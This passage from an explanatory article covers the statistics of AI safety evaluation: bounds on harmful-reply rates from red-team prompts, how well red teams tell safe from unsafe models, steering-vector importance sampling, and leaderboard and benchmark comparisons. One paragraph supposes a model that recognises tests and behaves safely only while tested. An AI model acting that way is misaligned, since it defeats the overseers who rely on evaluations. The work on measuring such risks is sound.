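| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

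Olmo's 0.3% is one request out of 313, so a red team that sent each request once would have found almost nothing. The higher figures matter for a model with millions of users, but they don't mean that a typical user is likely to see a harmful reply. They also depend on an automated judge, which has many more chances to mislabel a harmless reply as harmful in 10,000 replies than in one.

### When the bound is too low

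All these bounds assume independent trials. Red teams often write many variants of one idea, and a system that resists one variant will probably resist the others. Suppose the 520 prompts consist of 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. A beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, raises the upper bound when no prompt causes a failure from 0.57% to about 0.82%. With perfect correlation, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%. Kaur advises against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. In this example, doing so would give 1.1%, which is too pessimistic.

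A judge that misses harmful responses makes the bound too low as well. If its sensitivity is 80%, the 0.57% bound applies only to failures it can detect, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bound of 0.72% on all failures. False alarms make the bound too high. At a true harm rate of 0.1%, a set of 520 responses has only a 41% chance of containing any real failures, but a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would raise about five false alarms. People should therefore check every flagged response when failures are rare.

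The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a system refuses all 520 English test prompts but complies with half of harmful requests in an untested language. If 2% of real harmful requests are in that language, the system fails on at least 1% of all real harmful requests, well above the bound. Rewording matters too, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes to a request could shift the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

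Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. This is unsurprising, because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things. As Kaur acknowledges, the relevant comparison is with real attacks, and no large public collection of those seems to exist.

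### Red teams that can tell safe systems from unsafe ones

For a team of experts who adapt to each response, the trial is the whole campaign. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. A campaign that fails to break the system divides the odds that it is unsafe by (1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁). Kaur expresses this in bits, where each bit halves the odds:

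| Success against unsafe systems | Success against safe systems | Odds divided by | Evidence from one clean campaign | Chance of unsafe system, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

All three teams have the same attack success rate against unsafe systems, but their failures provide very different amounts of evidence that a system is safe. The second team would need more than five clean campaigns to provide as much evidence as one by the first. Its successes are even less informative, since each multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.90/0.85, an increase of only 6%. A team can succeed this often against safe systems when its success criteria are so loose that giving harmless information counts as a failure.

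Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match the first team's 3.17 bits when the unsafe system's harm rate is 0.1%. But the calculation assumes that the unsafe system's harm rate on the benchmark is only twice the safe system's, while the red team's campaign succeeds nine times as often against the unsafe system. The example shows how much evidence a team that discriminates this well would provide, but it doesn't show that expert teams usually do.

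To measure how well a red team tells safe systems from unsafe ones, an evaluator has to test it on systems whose safety is already known, without telling the team which is which. If the team broke 9 of 10 unsafe systems and 1 of 10 safe ones, the 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates would be 60% to 98% and 2% to 40%. At the observed rates, a campaign that finds no failures divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 9. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, it would divide them by only 1.5. Ten campaigns of each kind are already expensive, so most estimates of how well a team tells safe systems from unsafe ones will remain rough.

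The number of participants can matter more than the hours they spend. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous scientific knowledge, and counted a success only if someone got detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. If no one succeeded in a test like this, the result would put an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of similar participants who could succeed with similar effort, about 16 hours each. It would not bound the success rate of a specialist who spent a year on the problem, or of someone who needed only one answer.

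Clean results are even weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the red team's methods and behave safely in every campaign. The chance of a clean record is then at least 20% however many campaigns the team runs, so clean results can't reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of five. A reference model that doesn't recognise the test would make the team look more effective than it is. Running more campaigns of the same kind can't solve this problem, but making the test harder to recognise might.

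### Searching instead of waiting

Kaur's limits apply mainly to passive sampling, in which the evaluator waits for failures to occur at their natural rate. Testers who look for failures where they are most likely can do better. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of a model by adding a "steering vector" to its internal activations. The vector is the average difference between the activations for unsafe and safe examples. They sample *k* replies *x* from the unsafe version and correct for how much more likely it was to produce each one:

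estimated harm rate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*_original(*xᵢ*) / *p*_unsafe(*xᵢ*),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

If the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples from it have a 95% chance of containing none. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies half the time, and each is 5,000 times as likely as in the original. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain about 250 harmful replies. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate for the original model is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000.

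Angell and colleagues report that the method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. If the true rate of harmful replies is one in 10,000, that many samples will contain none 37% of the time, so agreement on a single request is weak evidence at that rate. Agreement across many requests is more convincing. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. It reduces the number of responses needed per request, but a red team still needs a varied set of requests.

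A different kind of search can prove a minimum harm rate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat all possible replies to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the branches along its path. A steering vector guides the search towards harmful replies, and the probabilities of those it finds add up to a lower bound on the harm rate. If the search finds three different harmful replies with probabilities of one in 100,000 each, the harm rate is at least three in 100,000. This bound holds with certainty, rather than with 95% confidence, provided the judge is right that the replies are harmful.

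Both methods need access to the model's internals, which outside red teams often lack. Search can show that a system is less safe than a clean sample suggests. If it finds no failures, though, Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound on the harm rate is zero, and the evaluator still needs ordinary sampling to get an upper bound.

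## Comparing benchmarks and reading rankings of many models

Someone who calls benchmark A "better" than benchmark B could mean any of three things, and each has a different sample:

| Claim | The sample |
|---|---|
| A model scores higher on A than on B | Two separate sets of items |
| A separates models more reliably | Whatever makes scores vary, such as items, judges or stages of training |
| A predicts some outside result better | Models |

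### A higher score on one benchmark

Miller's fictional model Galleon scores 65.5% on MATH and 83.6% on HumanEval. The benchmarks have different items, so the unpaired formula applies, and the interval for the 18-point gap runs from about 12 to 24 points. Chance doesn't explain a gap that large, but HumanEval's problems may be easier, so the gap is almost no evidence about whether Galleon is better at programming than at mathematics.

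Adding a second model makes the scores more informative. Dreadnought trails Galleon by 2.5 points on MATH and leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a swing of 5.6 points. Both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of each benchmark largely cancels out. The paired gaps have standard errors of about 0.7 and 2.1 points, which gives the swing a standard error of 2.2 and an interval from about 1.3 to 9.9. This is fair evidence that Dreadnought is relatively stronger at programming, even though its lead on HumanEval alone is inconclusive.

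### Separating models

A benchmark separates models well if their scores differ by much more than the noise in each score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures this for developers who train small models to decide how to train a large one. The paper defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. It defines noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by that model's average.

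One study used existing models trained on 25 different datasets and checked how often the dataset that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two larger ones. Across benchmarks, this success rate correlated at 0.79 with the ratio of signal to noise, but correlated little with either signal or noise alone. Changing how a benchmark is scored can improve the ratio. On one set of mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.9 when the study counted right answers and 88.6 when it measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution. The success rate rose from 51%, about the level of chance, to 90%.

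More items don't always make a benchmark better at ranking models. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and predicted the larger models' order slightly more often. Heineman and colleagues suspect that subjects with a low ratio contain more faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 most error-prone subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven. Their measure of noise also leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of items, so a benchmark with a high ratio can still have wide confidence intervals.

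Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, propose a discriminability score that has no noise term at all:

(standard deviation of the models' scores / their average) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart).

AIME 2024 gets 0.74 and MATH-500, another mathematics test, gets 0.16. But even with its two papers combined, AIME has only 30 problems, so one extra right answer is worth 3.3 points and counts as separating two models. Dividing by the average also favours hard tests. If the standard deviation is 15 points and every pair is separated, a test with an average of 20% scores 0.75 and one with an average of 80% scores 0.19. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones would swap the two scores. Heineman and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they divide both signal and noise by an average.

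Another approach is to count the pairs of models whose 95% intervals don't overlap. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports 13 of 15 such pairs on its own benchmark and 7 of 15 on BBQ, a test of social bias. As the paper notes, these counts can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the two differ in task, units and number of items. All six models also scored between 91% and 95% on BBQ, so there was little difference to detect.

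Many questions do not help separate the models. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), twelve models answered 406 questions. All twelve got the same 143 right and the same 5 wrong, so those 148 questions do not separate any pair of models. A question that *k* of the twelve models get right separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 pairs, which is 11 pairs if one model gets it wrong and 36 if six do.

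### Ranking systems and estimating their level

An item that every model gets right doesn't help to rank them, but it does help to estimate how good they are. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out what this means for benchmarks scored by language models, using about 350,000 verdicts from nine judges. If all systems face the same items and judges, a hard item or a strict judge lowers every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only interactions matter for ranking, such as an item that is unusually hard for one system or a judge that likes one system's style. For *n*_I items and *n*_J judges, the error variance of one system's score is

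ranking: σ²_SI/*n*_I + σ²_SJ/*n*_J + σ²_rest/(*n*_I *n*_J)

level: the same, plus σ²_I/*n*_I + σ²_J/*n*_J + σ²_IJ/(*n*_I *n*_J),

where S stands for system, I for item and J for judge. The gap between two systems has twice the ranking variance.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 5, differences in item difficulty shared by all systems have a variance of 1.0, the system-specific part has a variance of 0.25, and the judge adds no error. Estimating one system's level to within ±0.2 takes 120 items (1.25 × 1.96²/0.2²), while estimating the gap between two systems equally precisely takes 48 (0.50 × 1.96²/0.2²). If the same total variance is split equally between the shared and system-specific parts, which corresponds to the correlation of about 0.5 that Wang found typical, both tasks need 120 items. In practice, ranking may need more, because the gaps between leading systems are small and halving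 the margin takes four times as many items.

The term σ²_SJ/*n*_J doesn't contain the number of items, so grading more items doesn't reduce the error from a judge's preference for certain systems. With one judge on MT-Bench, the smallest gap that Anand counts as detectable falls only from 0.63 points with 30 items to 0.54 with 80. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points. These thresholds apply to the claim that other judges would agree, and the threshold is lower if a developer claims only that a named judge prefers the new version. The panel included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one, which probably raised these thresholds.

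Asking which of two answers is better almost eliminated disagreement between judges, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators who use this method need to show each pair in both orders.

Adding more items also fails to settle a ranking of models if each model needs extra software to act. Hardy and colleagues use a reliability coefficient, which is the variance of the true differences between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the ranking error. If the true differences have a standard deviation of 5 points and the error has one of 2.5 points, reliability is 25/(25 + 6.25), or 0.80. Across nine benchmarks for AI agents, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking combinations of a model and its software, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models alone. Unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability for the models alone by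 at most 0.10, because the missing information is how each model performs with other software. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three kinds of software. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If the standard deviation of the true differences in the earlier example fell to 2.5 points, the same test would have a reliability of 0.50.

### Predicting an outside result

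To find out whether a benchmark predicts, say, how well models do at real work, a researcher correlates its scores with the outside results. Each model supplies one point, so testing twelve models on 10,000 questions gives a sample of twelve. The usual interval for a correlation *r* comes from Fisher's transformation:

*z* = ½ ln[ (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) ], with SE = 1/√(*n* − 3).

For *r* = 0.80 and twelve models, *z* is 1.10 and its standard error is 1/√9, or 0.33. The interval for *z* runs from 0.45 to 1.75, which converts back to a correlation between 0.42 and 0.94. With 100 models, the interval for the correlation would be 0.72 to 0.86.

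The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If twelve related models provide as much information as six independent ones, the interval widens to about −0.03 to 0.98. Qian and colleagues use eleven models from four families to measure how well benchmarks agree, but nine are Qwen models or derived from them. The models also range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most benchmarks will rank a very large model above a very small one, so high agreement across this range doesn't show that the benchmarks would agree about closely matched models.

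Researchers often compare benchmarks using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. With very few models, they can calculate an exact P value by listing every possible order. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) does this for ten or fewer models and notes that the smallest possible two-sided P value is 2/*N*!. For four models this is 2/24, or 0.083, so even perfect agreement can't be significant at the 5% level.

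Intervals can be narrow even with few models when the correlation is close to 1. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares small and full versions of three document-retrieval tests on 18 to 24 models, and none of its three intervals extends below 0.88. Such close agreement is easier to achieve between two versions of the same test than between a benchmark and real work.

A high correlation may also come from shared methods rather than shared skills. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that the use of a language-model judge predicted similarity between benchmarks better than whether they measured the same concept. If the outside result also comes from a language-model judge, the correlation may partly reflect both judges giving higher scores to the same style.

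### Comparing two correlations

Suppose benchmark A has a correlation of 0.80 with the outside result and benchmark B has 0.60. Comparing their separate intervals would be a mistake because both correlations use the same models and the same outside results. A paired bootstrap keeps them together:

1. List each model with its score on A, its score on B and its outside result.
2. Draw models at random with replacement until the new list is as long as the original.
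3. Calculate both correlations from the new list and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Hardy and colleagues used this method to test whether a statistical estimate of each model's ability predicts rankings on outside benchmarks better than a simple average score does. On SWE-bench Verified, with 20 models, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.76 and the average had 0.53. The interval for the difference of 0.22 ran from −0.05 to 0.50. The estimate also did better on three other benchmarks, which strengthens the case for it somewhat, although the comparisons share the same underlying data. Those three comparisons had only six or seven models each, and a resample of six models contains only four different ones on average. Hardy and colleagues treat all the intervals as exploratory.

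If the models come from several families, the analyst should resample whole families. This method needs more than a handful of families, just as clustered standard errors need many clusters. Resampling only the models treats the benchmark's items as fixed, so the analyst must also resample the items to support a claim about new ones.

### Twenty models, 190 pairs

A leaderboard of 20 models contains 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false differences on average. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them, but if all scores had equal standard errors and equal correlations, the chance of at least one false difference would still be about 92%.

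The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so testing each of *m* pairs at 0.05/*m* keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, however the tests are related. For 190 pairs, the threshold is P < 0.00026, and the matching confidence intervals extend 3.65 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96.

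Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the P values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by *m*, the next by *m* − 1 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026), in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, applied it to four comparisons of models that sorted 546 patients' descriptions by medical specialty:

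| Pair | Only one model right | P | Multiplier | Holm P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 and 22 | 0.0010 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Gemini and Grok | 17 and 6 | 0.0347 | 3 | 0.104 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 and 39 | 0.2218 | 2 | 0.444 |
| SVM and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 and 38 | 0.4701 | 1 | 0.470 |

Gemini was right on 90.3% of the descriptions (95% interval 87.5% to 92.5%) and Grok on 88.3% (85.3% to 90.7%). The wide overlap between these intervals is irrelevant because they don't account for both models answering the same items. The paired bootstrap interval for the gap does, and it runs from 0.4 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero. The result lost its significance only because of the correction. With the mid-*P* version of McNemar's test, *P* would be 0.023 before the correction and 0.068 after it.

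Even correcting for four tests may not be enough. Gemini and Grok had the highest and lowest scores of the study's five language models. If Ali and colleagues chose the pair for that reason, they in effect picked the largest of the ten pairwise differences, and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests would give P = 0.35.

Corrected tests also give a range for each model's rank. If two of the 20 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its rank is between 3 and 11.

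An evaluator who fixes one comparison in advance doesn't need to correct it for multiple comparisons. Suppose a company decides before an evaluation to test only whether its new model beats its current one. That test has a 5% false-positive rate whether the evaluation includes two models or two hundred. With 20 models, correcting for all 190 pairs would make the test less likely to detect a real difference, just to guard against errors in 189 comparisons that the company won't act on. A reader who searches the same leaderboard for any significant gap does need the correction. The exemption is convincing only if the company recorded its choice before seeing the results, since otherwise it could have picked the most favourable pair afterwards.

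### Why the top score is too high

The top score on a leaderboard is biased upward, like the success rate of the best of many attacks, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and each answers a separate set of 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the highest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner would score about 74%. If the models all answered the same questions and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would still score about 73%. The bias is smaller when one model is much more accurate than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which model wins.

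Developers can add to this bias by testing many variants privately and submitting only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Outsiders rarely know the number, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. If *k* variants are no better than the competitor, the chance that the best one leads by more than *m* is at most

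P(lead > *m*) = E[ 1 − Φ( (*m* − *G*)/√(1 − ρ) )^*k* ],

where scores have a variance of 1, ρ is the correlation between variants' scores, Φ is the cumulative normal probability and *G* is the luck that all the variants' leads share. For a given *G*, the *k*th power is the chance that every variant stays below *m*, and E averages over the possible values of *G*. Identical variants add no new chances to win, while unrelated ones add the most. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants raise the threshold as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

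They then examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were significant, even before correcting for hidden variants. Neighbours in a list of almost 400 models are bound to be close, so the leaderboard may still separate its best models from its worst. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. Under two of the correlations they assumed, this lead would remain significant after correcting for 13 to 17 hidden variants. For it to remain significant with 27, the variants' scores would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates.

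Outsiders can't measure that correlation, and its value depends on what counts as the sample. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects of MMLU. Their results therefore show what a claim depends on, but not whether any developer tested hidden variants. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many candidates they tested, but admit that the number alone doesn't prove the developer fixed the set of candidates before seeing any scores. Operators could instead score each submitted model on new questions that weren't used to choose it.
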